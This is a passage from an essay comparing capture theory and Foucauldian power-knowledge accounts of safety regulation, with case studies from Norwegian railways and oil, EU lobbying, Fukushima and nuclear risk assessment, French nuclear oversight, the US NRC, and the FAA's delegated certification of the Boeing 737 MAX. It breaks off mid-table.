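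Henriqson and colleagues think the vocabulary makes conflicts between safety and production difficult to discuss, because it is based on the assumption that everyone in an organisation shares the same values. They think it also encourages workers to police their own behaviour and gives regulators a way to compare and steer whole organisations. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, add that researchers survey the attitudes of individuals and then draw conclusions about the culture of the organisation. Consultants place companies on a ladder of cultural progress, and they earn more if every client's position shows both considerable progress and considerable room for improvement.

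The publication counts show only that the term became popular. Academic publishing was also growing, and a useful idea would have spread in the same way. To show that the vocabulary suppressed conflict, a researcher would have to find conflicts that people stopped raising because of it.

*When safety science meets the practitioners*, a study of Norway's railways by Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen, describes an older way of managing safety that relied on detailed knowledge of signals, tracks and trains. Train drivers and traffic controllers had to master the traffic safety rules to qualify, and the head of the safety office reported directly to the managing director of the state railway. In 1993 the railway appointed a director of health, safety and environment, and the head of the safety office dropped two tiers in the hierarchy. A new regulator followed in 1996. At first it hired only two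 people with a background in railway safety, and many of its staff came from the oil industry. The regulator audited management systems instead of inspecting track, and it concluded that the body running the railway lines had no visible safety management system.

On 4 January 2000, two trains collided at Åsta, killing 19 people. The official commission blamed a basic lack of safety management, and its report led to more money and status for the new approach. But the head of the traffic safety office had told senior managers in two meetings in 1995 and in memos in 1996 and 1997 that the line lacked automatic train control, which stops a train if the driver fails to brake for a red signal. The managers did not act. The managing director later said he could not remember receiving the 1996 memo. Almklov and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that the warnings might have had more effect if the man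 who gave them had kept his old position. They cannot show this, and managers might have ignored him anyway because of the cost.

The new approach also did some good, as risk analyses led the railway to change the layout of new stations and to clarify responsibilities before it reorganised. But when a project group tried to derive new traffic rules from general risk principles, it did not trust the result. It went back to the existing rules and the knowledge of railway staff, and used risk analysis to check the revisions.

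Almklov and colleagues found a similar shift in Norwegian shipping, drawing on interviews with around 80 seafarers and some 300 hours of observation on cargo ships. An international code requires every ship to have a safety management system, and small family firms needed consultants to write theirs. One captain recalled a system that began at about 43 pages and grew until he could no longer say how long it was. The five companies that certify these systems for the government also sell advice on developing them. The Norwegian sociologist Stein Bråten called such a situation a model monopoly, in which only one side has the concepts needed to take part in a discussion. He thought teaching the weaker side the same concepts would probably preserve or worsen the imbalance, because that side then comes to see the matter as the stronger side does.

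Capture theory would explain little about the railway, because the regulator was strict with the organisation it oversaw and the methods that displaced the older knowledge came from safety professionals. If anyone lost out, it was passengers and people inside the regulated industry.

### Power and resistance in Norway's oil industry

Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority looks gentle to foreign observers. Its rules mostly set goals, companies are responsible for the safety of their own operations, and officials prefer dialogue to punishment. Forseth and Rosness studied this approach in *Dialogue in asymmetrical power relations* and related studies. They held focus groups with officials in 2016 and 2018, read a selection of investigation reports, and analysed raw data from 36 earlier group interviews that a team from a government-commissioned expert committee had held with the regulator and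 other parties.

They found that the regulator had more power than its manner suggested, and that it set the terms of its discussions with companies. Officials refused to recommend solutions, even though some small companies wanted such advice, because a company that followed it could hand the responsibility back to them. The officials could also end discussions and give orders. In 2017, after discussions failed to resolve electrical problems on the Goliat platform in the Barents Sea, they halted its operation.

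The regulator also drew power from its choice of words. Its investigation reports rarely made an individual the subject of a sentence and described violations as failures of the company's management system. This discouraged scapegoating and put the company's reputation as a responsible operator at stake. Forseth and Rosness argue that the regulator uses this process, which they call identity construction, to promote compliance. A company that wants officials to see it as responsible has a reason to comply before anyone threatens a fine.

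Some companies resisted by asking the regulator to merge several violations into one broad category so that the published total would look smaller, but the regulator refused. Others answered late or were slow to hand over strategic documents. A safety representative described "window dressing" before official visits.

The officials believed that dialogue led companies to find solutions that went beyond the legal minimum, but this is the regulator's judgement of its own method. Trade unions saw more incidents after the industry cut costs, and questioned whether the sanctions were sufficient. Norway's Auditor General investigated and concluded that the regulator was too reluctant to use strong sanctions, though he did not propose giving up dialogue. Foucault's ideas help to show how the regulator influenced companies without punishing them, but not whether it influenced them enough.

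Money and politics also affect how much a regulator can achieve through talk. *Permitted to be powerful* (2018) compares the petroleum regulator with the Norwegian Maritime Authority, which has equal formal authority over safety and uses similar rules. The Maritime Authority oversees many shipping companies that have low incomes and can move elsewhere. It wants them to choose it over other countries' authorities, so they can get away with meeting only the minimum standard. Oil companies have more resources, and their regulator gets more from them. An economist would have predicted this difference from the companies' options alone, without analysing the language used.

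### Lobbying over what counts as evidence

Companies can also try to change how regulators judge evidence. *Science, the endless frontier of regulatory capture* (Saltelli, Dankel and colleagues, 2022) describes an "epistemic ladder" that lobbyists climb. On the lowest rung, they dispute findings or the methods behind them. Higher up, they try to influence or discredit the institutions that produce scientific advice. At the top, they promote a view of the world in which regulation itself seems undesirable, which Saltelli and colleagues connect with cultural capture.

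They place five European cases on the ladder. The lowest concerns neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides. Bees may forage up to 9 kilometres from the hive, and the chemical may harm them slowly as it builds up. The standard regulatory tests were poor at detecting such effects, but researchers who studied more realistic exposures found them. This case resembles the valve and its residue, except that pesticide companies supply most of the information in an application and have an obvious interest in which tests count.

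Three cases concern the institutions that give scientific advice. The European Commission's first chief scientific adviser, Anne Glover, had a grand mandate but resources that she described as "close to zero", so she had little means of checking what lobbyists told her. The group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence had 52 members, including four ethicists. One of the ethicists, Thomas Metzinger, complained that the group had removed "red lines" that developers must not cross because industry representatives wanted a positive vision. The Brussels Declaration of 2017, a set of principles for using science in policy, told scientists to be less arrogant and said that industry had every right to a hearing. Critics later found that 20 of the 165 people it listed came from organisations with links to the tobacco or alcohol industries.

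The "innovation principle" is at the top of the ladder. It would make officials assess how any new policy affects innovation. A lobby group for fossil fuel, chemical and tobacco companies launched it in 2013, and it first appeared in an official EU document in late 2015. In 2018, more than a third of the members of the European Parliament who voted on a large research programme wanted to delete the principle. Without disputing any particular study, it gives officials a new question to ask about every rule, which companies are well placed to answer.

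Two of the five authors work for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and two of the cases rest on their own investigations. Saltelli and colleagues picked cases that fit the ladder, so the cases cannot show how often lobbyists climb it or fail to. But for the innovation principle they had emails and meeting records obtained under freedom of information law, which are better evidence of intent than most accusations of capture rest on. Their argument builds on capture theory and does not depend on Foucault, but their cases suggest that the two accounts can overlap, since a company may deliberately try to change what counts as knowledge.

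### Does the account have a standard of right and wrong?

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in 1981 that Foucault had described modern power acutely but had left himself unable to say what was wrong with it. If power is everywhere and all knowledge depends on it, he needs a further reason to prefer resistance to submission. In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas similarly argued that Foucault relied on moral standards he never stated, since he plainly sides with the prisoners and patients in his histories. Habermas added that if every claim to truth is an effect of power, the same must apply to Foucault's own claims.

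Anyone who uses the power-knowledge account to criticise a regulator faces a serious difficulty. A manufacturer's bench test gives power to some people and takes it from others, but a union's residue test would do the same. Because the account finds power in both tests, it can't be used to decide which one the regulator should adopt.

Foucault was concerned with morality. A 1980 interview, *Power, Moral Values, and the Intellectual*, opens with the interviewer reminding him that he had just called himself a moralist. *The Subject and Power* also contains the beginnings of a reply. It distinguishes power relations in general from domination, in which a long struggle has ended in a situation that people more or less take for granted and cannot easily reverse. This distinction suggests testing a regulator by whether people who bear the risk can get officials to reconsider how they define and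 measure it. The fitter could not, while the Norwegian companies had at least a chance to argue.

The test is useful but incomplete. It rests on the assumption that people ought to be able to challenge those who govern them, which Habermas also believed and tried to justify. It also can't be used to decide how safe a valve should be. A critic of a regulator can take a safety standard from another source, such as the law or a cost-benefit analysis, and use Foucault only to find out how the regulator came to miss something. Carpenter and Moss also have to take their idea of the public interest from outside their own account.

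The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg criticised Habermas in turn. Habermas describes how people would settle disputes if only the better argument counted, but Flyvbjerg objected that this offers little guidance when one side is powerful enough to ignore arguments. In *Rationality and Power* (1998), he followed a plan for the centre of Aalborg, Denmark, over more than a decade. The planners wanted to reduce car traffic and improve conditions for buses, cyclists and pedestrians. The local chamber of commerce, which had close ties to politicians and the press, feared that shops would lose customers who came by car. The city built parts of the plan but dropped or weakened many of the restrictions on cars, and traffic in the centre did not fall as the planners had intended.

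Flyvbjerg concluded that powerful people often decide what counts as knowledge, and use technical studies to justify choices they have already made. The powerful need good arguments less than the weak do, so reason has most influence where power is fairly balanced. He also openly defended democracy and the public's interest in the plan. In his view, norms come from the shared history of a particular society, and a researcher can defend them without proving that they hold everywhere. That would not satisfy Habermas, but it does show that a follower of Foucault can criticise a decision and give reasons. However, Aalborg's shopkeepers lobbied to protect their trade, as Stigler would have expected.

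### Could evidence ever count against it?

Another objection is that the account fits any outcome. If an oil company obeys the regulator, a follower of Foucault can say that it has disciplined itself. If the company objects, the follower can call this resistance, which Foucault said would always be present. Even a late reply to a letter can count as resistance, although the company may just have been short of staff.

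The general thesis probably can't be refuted. Foucault offered his rules for studying power as "cautionary prescriptions", advice on where to look, and few historians would expect such advice to be true or false. But people who use it make narrower claims that can be refuted. Suppose a researcher claims that the bench test kept inspectors from noticing residue. If she is right, fitters should have noticed the residue and had trouble getting anyone to record it. Inspectors in a country with a different test should have asked about it sooner, even if the industry there was equally powerful. Her claim is wrong if the files show instead that inspectors considered residue and rejected it on good evidence, or that no fitter ever saw a problem.

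The order of events also matters, because Flyvbjerg's claim that technical studies justified earlier decisions would fail if the studies had come first and changed the planners' minds. The railway study has dated memos showing that an employee knew about the missing equipment and told senior managers. But it has no comparison with a railway that kept its old hierarchy, so nobody can tell how much his demotion mattered. Most safety research that uses Foucault has the same weakness because it consists of single cases. Researchers often selected interviews for their relevance to the theme, and they rarely stated in advance what finding would have counted against their interpretation.

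### What each account explains

The power-knowledge account explains how a regulator and a company can share a blind spot that neither wanted. It also explains why a regulator's own method can silence people inside the industry, as may have happened on Norway's railways, and why a union may have to learn the official vocabulary before anyone will listen to it. Capture theory has trouble explaining these cases because it focuses on industries that intend to benefit and do benefit.

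Capture theory is better at explaining who wins. It can explain why a company with a billion at stake lobbies harder than residents who each stand to lose a little, why a regulator of mobile shipowners is weaker than a regulator of rich oil companies, and why officials may keep quiet about what they know. It also accounts for plain self-interest. Dekker and Nyce recall that Boeing's representatives blamed two mysterious 737 crashes on pilots pressing the wrong rudder pedal, before it emerged that a rudder component needed an expensive repair. The cost of the repair is enough to explain why a manufacturer would prefer to blame the pilots, without a theory of discourse.

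The two accounts also lead to different predictions about reform. Suppose a government replaced all its valve inspectors with well-paid outsiders who had no ties to the industry but had taken the same course. If capture was the problem, the new inspectors should be stricter. If the problem was the test method, they should overlook the residue just as their predecessors did. If the government instead kept the old inspectors and made them test fouled valves, the tests would expose the residue, but inspectors who had been protecting the industry would find some other way to be lenient.

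## Deciding which dangers count: risk calculation in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators list the dangers a plant must withstand, and since the 1970s they have attached probabilities to many of them. A historian can therefore often find out who put a danger on the list, who kept one off it, and what they knew at the time. This makes nuclear power a good field for telling shared blind spots from deliberate influence. The best-documented case is Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. A tsunami wrecked the plant in March 2011, three years after its owner had calculated that a wave of similar height was possible.

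### How a danger gets into the calculation

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of events that the rules require it to withstand. Engineers choose the events, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, the strongest earthquake they expect at the site, and a flood of a certain height. For each event, they use deliberately pessimistic assumptions to calculate whether the plant would shut down and keep its fuel cool. *Supplely regulating nuclear risks* (Mangeon and Pallez, 2017) reports that American regulators adopted this "deterministic" approach in the 1960s, together with successive layers of protection, and that an international consensus soon formed around it. An event outside the design basis can still happen, but the owner does not have to design the plant for it in the same way.

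Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how likely an accident is. They list the events that could start one and estimate how often each occurs. They then draw a branching diagram of what follows if each safety system works or fails, multiply the probabilities along every path that ends in damage to the reactor core, and add up the results. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, led the first large study of this kind, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

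Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once in 10 years and then needs one of two diesel generators to pump cooling water. Each generator fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 demands, so the core overheats once in 100,000 years. But both generators are in the same basement. If a flood that also cuts the power lines fills that basement once in 1,000 years, the core overheats about once in 1,000 years, a hundred times as often as in the first estimate.

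Including the flood also changes which improvement looks worth buying. The table shows how often the core would overheat if the owner added a third generator in the same basement or instead built a wall that kept out 99 of every 100 such floods.

| | Flood left out | Flood included |
|---|---|---|
| Two generators | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 990 years |
| Third generator in the basement | Once in 10 million years | Once in 1,000 years |
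| Flood wall instead | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 50,000 years |

An analyst who left out the flood would tell the regulator that a third generator makes the plant a hundred times safer and that the wall does nothing. Her arithmetic would be correct, but both conclusions would be wrong. The omission then affects other people's work. Inspectors check generators because the calculation shows that generators matter, the owner collects data on generator failures, and nobody has a figure to support building a wall.

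Analysts rely on judgement at almost every step. They decide which events to list and which to dismiss as too rare, and they estimate how often a tired operator will misread a gauge. They must also guess how often one cause, such as bad fuel, will stop both generators. If only a tenth of each generator's failures come from causes that stop the other too, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Analysts have plenty of records of single failures but few of joint failures, and they may have none for a flood that comes once in 1,000 years.

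Engineers knew before the 2011 Fukushima accident that flooding could disable a nuclear plant's safety equipment. In December 1999, a storm pushed water over the sea defences at the Blayais plant in south-western France and disabled some of the safety pumps for two reactors.

### How Fukushima's tsunami height was set

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained its first licence for Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s, it assumed a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the height a Chilean earthquake had produced at a nearby port in 1960. The main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and most of the emergency generators were in basements.

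In February 2002, after about two years of deliberation, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for calculating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. The power companies paid for the research, and some of their employees sat on the committee that wrote the method. TEPCO applied it and got a height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, according to its *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011). The company then raised some pumps and made some buildings watertight. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), accepted this. In 2008, the Japan Electric Association included the method in its guidelines for earthquake-resistant design.

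Under this method, engineers took the largest earthquake on record for each stretch of seabed, varied its details, and calculated the highest wave. The records they used showed no large earthquake in the deep trench off Fukushima, so they modelled none there. In July 2002, however, the government's earthquake research body concluded that a great tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. TEPCO left this forecast to the civil engineers, who took it up in a study of probabilistic methods that began in 2003. TEPCO followed the study and tested the new method on its Fukushima sites in 2006, but kept basing its defences on the old wave height.

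In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that an earthquake of the kind in the government forecast could send water to a height of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, more than 5 metres above the ground under the reactor buildings. A second calculation, based on traces of a tsunami in the year 869, gave about 9 metres. Senior managers did not order new defences, and asked the civil engineers to study the matter further. TEPCO gave NISA the higher figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami about 13 metres high flooded the plant, disabled all but one of its emergency generators, and led to meltdowns in three reactors.

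Each account of expert influence explains part of this history. In 2002, the engineers might have sincerely left out a large earthquake off Fukushima, because the accepted method began with recorded earthquakes and there was no record of one there. This fits Foucault's thesis that power and knowledge sustain each other, since the companies that had to meet the standard also paid for the science behind it. By 2008, TEPCO's managers had a numerical estimate of the danger, but they could treat it as a trial calculation because it came from outside the accepted method. They had a motive to wait because a sea wall would be expensive, and the method gave them a respectable reason to do so.

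### Why the Diet's commission found capture

The most detailed evidence about the regulator comes from NAIIC, the independent commission that Japan's parliament created to investigate the accident. The commission interviewed more than 1,000 people and had the legal power to demand documents. In its July 2012 report, it concluded that the accident was "a profoundly manmade disaster" and that the industry had captured its regulators.

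NAIIC, the Diet's commission, found that officials asked the power companies what they wanted before introducing a new rule. One example concerns a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside power and its emergency generators. In the 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body that wrote safety guidelines, told the companies they need not plan for a long blackout because it was so unlikely, then asked them to write the justification for this decision. NISA handed over the evidence only after NAIIC used its legal powers.

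The regulators also let companies miss deadlines. They issued new earthquake guidelines in 2006 and told companies to check existing plants against them. TEPCO privately put off finishing its check until January 2016 and had not made the necessary improvements to the three reactors that later melted down. According to NAIIC, the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave it no specific instructions. For accidents worse than the design basis, the regulators relied on voluntary measures. The companies lobbied to keep these measures voluntary because they feared that binding rules would lead to shutdowns and help residents who were suing to close plants.

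This evidence comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture. Regulators were repeatedly lenient, the companies had sought that leniency, and documents show some of the exchanges. NAIIC also traced the capture partly to the regulators' lack of expertise, as McCarty's work on agency capacity would predict. It is harder to show what would have happened under an independent regulator. Carnegie Endowment (2012) argued that the plant would have withstood the tsunami if TEPCO and NISA had followed the best international practice. But in June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe evacuees compensation, because a sea wall built for the forecast wave would probably not have stopped the real one, which came from a far larger earthquake. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that watertight doors could have protected the equipment.

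Courts also disagreed with the Diet's commission about how clear the warning had been. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a private inquiry that returned to the accident after ten years, notes that the criminal investigation and trials revealed how TEPCO's management had deferred tsunami measures. But the courts acquitted the executives, partly because the judges doubted that the government's forecast was reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant. The Supreme Court made the acquittals final in March 2025. The verdicts suggest that the 2002 forecast looked less certain at the time than it does now. They do not refute the finding of capture, because a company can capture its regulator even if its executives commit no crime.

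### Was it belief or policy instead?

Many Japanese critics blame a "safety myth". Companies and officials had assured host towns and judges for decades that a serious accident could not happen, so any new precaution looked like an admission that the old plants were dangerous. On this view, the regulators shared TEPCO's beliefs rather than serving the company. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired NAIIC, extended this idea to Japanese culture in his preface, blaming habits of obedience, group loyalty and reluctance to question authority.

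The Onagawa plant counts against the broadest version of this explanation. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, was also Japanese and had the same regulator, and the plant was closer to the earthquake. But Tohoku Electric had built it almost 15 metres above sea level, because one of its engineers had insisted on taking old tsunamis seriously, and its reactors shut down safely. TEPCO's 2008 calculations are also hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that nothing could happen. The myth probably better explains why the regulators did not press for answers. It also gave TEPCO a reason to keep quiet, whether or not its managers believed it.

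Government policy is a stronger rival explanation to capture. After the oil crises of the 1970s, Japan's leaders wanted nuclear power to make the country less dependent on imported fuel. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted the technology, so an official who closed a plant would have been working against his own ministry. An inspector in that position might be lenient even if no company asked him to be. However, the policy did not require regulators to let the companies write the case for ignoring blackouts. Promotion can explain why NISA was weak, but lobbying helps to explain how it handled particular rules. The government Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* gave a broader explanation, attributing the scale of the disaster to a combination of poor prevention, poor preparation and mistakes in the response.

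### Can anyone check a one-in-a-million claim?

In *Empires built on sand*, Ramana and Downer use the American approval of the AP1000, a reactor designed by Westinghouse, to argue that claims about catastrophic reactor accidents rest on different foundations from most engineering claims. They argue that politicians and the public trust these claims because they do not know this. Their conclusion is more radical than the view that Fukushima shows only that Japanese analysts left something out and should do better next time.

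Most engineers can test their predictions. A manufacturer that expects one pump in 100 to fail can run several hundred pumps and count the failures. Westinghouse calculated that an AP1000 reactor would suffer core damage about once in two million years of operation. By a statistical rule of thumb, engineers would need about three times that long, or six million years of operation, without such an accident to confirm the figure with 95 per cent confidence. If all of the world's 420 or so reactors were AP1000s, this would take about 14,000 years.

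The regulator must therefore judge the calculation by examining its assumptions. Experts may disagree about these even when they have the same drawings. In 2010, John Ma, a structural engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, formally dissented from his colleagues' approval of the AP1000's outer shield building because he thought much of its wall was too brittle. Neither side could test enough full-size shield buildings to measure how often they failed. The commission approved the design in 2011.

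The operating record gives a rough check on the safety of reactors in general, and the result is unfavorable. The world's power reactors have run for around 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered a major meltdown (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), a rate of about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Defenders of newer designs can fairly reply that none of the five was a modern reactor and that the industry learned from each accident, but if the old record does not apply to new designs, it cannot confirm their safety either.

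In answer to the wider objection, the risk analyst George Apostolakis, an engineer who later served on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004) that regulators should use the final number alongside the older deterministic rules and safety margins, and never base a decision on it alone. He called this approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". Analysts can measure the failure rates of many components, and they can publish a range for the risk instead of a single figure. The main benefit of the exercise is to show where a plant is weak. Rasmussen's 1975 study drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, which few designers worried about, four years before a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

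This is a good defence of doing the calculation, and analysts can even cite Fukushima in support, since TEPCO had a probabilistic tsunami method and did not act on it. But the ranking of weaknesses is only as complete as the list of events. In the example of the two generators, the analyst who left out the flood got both the ranking and the total wrong. Ramana and Downer's argument is strongest where a regulator treats a tiny probability as a measured fact and uses it to dismiss a danger, as Japan's regulator did with the long blackout.

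### The French technical dialogue

French experts were suspicious of such numbers from the start. In July 1977, the Ministry of Industry wrote to Électricité de France (EDF), the state company that ran the country's power reactors, recommending that each reactor's chance of causing unacceptable consequences not exceed one in a million per year. EDF answered that the recommendation was not well founded and in any case premature. The following March, the ministry replied that its figures were only orders of magnitude. Mangeon and Pallez found these letters among about 300 archive documents. At the time, the ministry's safety letters were unpublished and did not bind EDF.

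EDF's objection had some merit if nobody could verify such a figure, but a published limit would have given outsiders a standard to hold EDF to. The French relied instead on a "technical dialogue", in which EDF, the regulator and a public institute of safety experts discussed each plant until they agreed. Their American and British colleagues called it "French cooking". Most of the participants had attended the same schools and moved between the same few organisations. The institute belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had developed France's reactors, and all these bodies answered in some way to the Ministry of Industry.

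The regulator began with a small staff and little technical competence, so the Atomic Energy Commission and EDF drafted the basic safety rules. France had about thirty of these in the mid-1980s, whereas the American regulator had published nearly a hundred guides by the end of the 1970s. Having few, flexible rules suited a government that wanted to build plants quickly. France took six years on average to build one, against ten in the United States. Mangeon and Pallez think officials probably also avoided binding rules to prevent public hearings and lawsuits from opponents of nuclear power. If so, the government itself kept the people whom the rules protected from having a say in them, without EDF needing to capture anyone.

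Rolina (2010), in *Prescrire la sureté, négocier l'expertise*, observed the dialogue while working for more than three years with about a dozen specialists in human factors, the study of how people and organisations affect safety, at the public institute that advises the regulator. He followed three of their reviews in detail, attending over 40 meetings and carrying out more than 80 interviews. The reviews covered an experimental reactor, a series of incidents in a laboratory, and how EDF managed the skills of its plant staff.

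The operators influenced these reviews from beginning to end. In the first review, the operator refused to let the specialist interview the people who ran the reactor. In the review of skills, EDF kept its personnel policies out of the study by arguing that they were off topic. Operators also saw the draft conclusions, asked for changes in wording, and negotiated deadlines. In one meeting, an operator agreed to a recommendation to analyse a risky task if it could have 18 months, and the specialist accepted.

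The specialists did not always give way. When the file on the experimental reactor was not detailed enough, the institute warned the operator that it might be limited to handling much less nuclear material, and the operator produced a fuller analysis. EDF objected that a demand for information about cancelled training courses was costly and unsupported. The specialists defended the demand before a committee of senior experts, which upheld it, and the regulator later made it a formal request. EDF also admitted that the review had revealed weaknesses it had not noticed in its supervision of contractors.

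Rolina concludes that capture theory fits these negotiations badly, and he explains them instead by gaps in knowledge. Nobody could say how much safer a given number of extra training days would make a plant, so the specialists could not prove that a recommendation was worth its cost, and the operators could always dispute it. This explanation is persuasive, but vigorous argument does not rule out weak capture, in which regulation still does good but less than it should. An operator that decides whom the experts may interview can keep some dangers off the agenda and then argue sincerely about the rest. Rolina was also an insider, who did his research in the institute's human factors department and was a consultant to the institute when he published it.

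### When governments break up the alliance

Political scientists use the term "iron triangle" for a stable alliance of officials, politicians and an industry that keeps others out of policy on that industry. In *Breaking the iron triangle around nuclear safety regulation*, Andrews-Speed and Putra (2024) compared attempts in France, Japan and India to break such alliances and create an effectively independent regulator. They found that a serious nuclear accident can give reformers an opportunity, but that existing conditions largely determine how far and how fast reform goes. In all three countries, the attitudes and power of the political elite seemed to matter most, ahead of civil society and pressure from international organisations.

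France, Japan and India moved toward independent nuclear regulators at very different speeds. France created a legally independent regulator in 2006, twenty years after Chernobyl. That regulator later became much stricter, and in autumn 2016 a search for faulty parts led to the shutdown of 21 of the country's 58 reactors, despite fears about the winter electricity supply. Japan abolished NISA and opened a new authority outside the economics ministry within 18 months of Fukushima. India's government introduced a bill for an independent regulator in 2011, but parliament never passed it. The existing board kept reporting to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also ran the department that built the reactors.

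A comparison of three countries is too small to show which cause matters most, and "elite politics" is easier to recognise after a reform than before it. The comparison is still relevant to the dispute about capture, because if politicians decide whether a nuclear regulator becomes independent, they can also decide whether it stays independent.

### The American regulator under political pressure

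The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long been the model of an independent nuclear regulator. Congress created it in the 1970s by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Five commissioners from both parties run it, with fixed terms intended to protect them from the president.

That protection has weakened sharply since 2025. That February, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their important rules to the White House for review. In May, he ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, cut staff, and rewrite its regulations, with final versions due by November 2026. In June, he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. At the start of 2026, the commission still had the same legal duties, but it had much less freedom from the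 White House in how it carried them out.

The order of May 2025 also directs the commission to reconsider its long-held assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. Many experts defend this assumption as prudent, while others think it exaggerates the risk of low doses. If the commission adopted a threshold below which it treated radiation as harmless, its calculations would leave out any illness from smaller doses, even though no reactor had changed.

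The public evidence suggests that this pressure is political direction. The president gave his instructions openly, with the declared goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. He was building on a 2024 law, passed by large majorities of both parties in Congress, that directed the commission to license reactors more efficiently. Voters can judge such a policy, and its supporters argue that slow licensing also does harm by prolonging the use of coal and gas.

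Industry may still have influenced some of this. The reactor start-up Last Energy joined Texas and Utah in suing the commission in December 2024 to free small reactors from full federal licensing, and several companies stand to gain from faster approval. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture includes the capture of politicians, so emails or drafts showing that such companies had shaped the order against the public interest would make this a case of capture.

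Political direction can also make a regulator more dependent on industry without anyone intending it. A licence applicant submits its own risk assessment, and the commission's engineers need time to check it for omissions. If the commission has fewer engineers and a fixed deadline, they will have to take more of the assessment on trust.

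## Letting manufacturers' engineers approve their own designs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to determine on its behalf whether their own company's products meet the rules. In Dessein's model, an agency does better to delegate approval when the experts' bias is small compared with the agency's ignorance. Delegation seemed to work well for decades. Then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

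### How delegated approval works

An American aircraft manufacturer needs three kinds of approval from the FAA. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the safety rules. A production certificate confirms that the factory can build to that design repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

A company seeking a type certificate first writes certification plans, which list the rules that apply to each part of the design and the analyses and tests that will show compliance. The FAA decides which findings of compliance to make itself and which to delegate. After the company's engineers run the tests, an FAA engineer examines the results for the findings the agency has kept and determines whether the design complies. For delegated findings, an authorised representative does this. The representative is a company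 employee who acts for the FAA when signing. The FAA reviews some of the representatives' work, selected by risk, and issues the certificate. It remains responsible for the result even when a representative has signed.

The FAA's policy is to let the manufacturer's engineers approve well-understood, low-risk items and to review safety-critical or new items itself. But it learns what is new mainly from the company's plans. If a company presents a new function as a small addition to an old one, its own engineers may therefore approve the function instead of the FAA. The problem is greatest with a derivative, an updated version of an approved aircraft, because the FAA amends the old certificate and concentrates on the changes.

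*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, traces how this system developed. The FAA has delegated design approvals for more than 50 years, and other countries' authorities also delegate them. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, some of them company employees and others independent consultants, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009. The FAA then authorised companies rather than individuals, and experienced companies could select and manage their own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500.

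Boeing's managers and advisers also began to act as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists received. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees under the earlier system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he believed that this check no longer existed.

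### How MCAS passed through the system

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy commercial pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which it read from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

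In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed what to call the software. According to an internal email, they worried that emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s had. An authorised representative agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the meeting had simply decided to keep using the name, which omits the decision to describe the software differently to outsiders.

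The FAA delegated more of the work as the project advanced. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, and the FAA's share had fallen from about two thirds to 13 per cent. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA had commissioned, found that the agency at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too.

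Meanwhile, Boeing was making the software, MCAS, more powerful. Boeing had first intended it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but in March 2016 extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. At about the same time, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The three most relevant FAA offices knew very different amounts about the redesign.

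| FAA office | Its part in the approval | What its staff knew about the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised Boeing's representatives and had delegated the MCAS findings to them | Nothing until after the first crash, because Boeing had not updated the plans |
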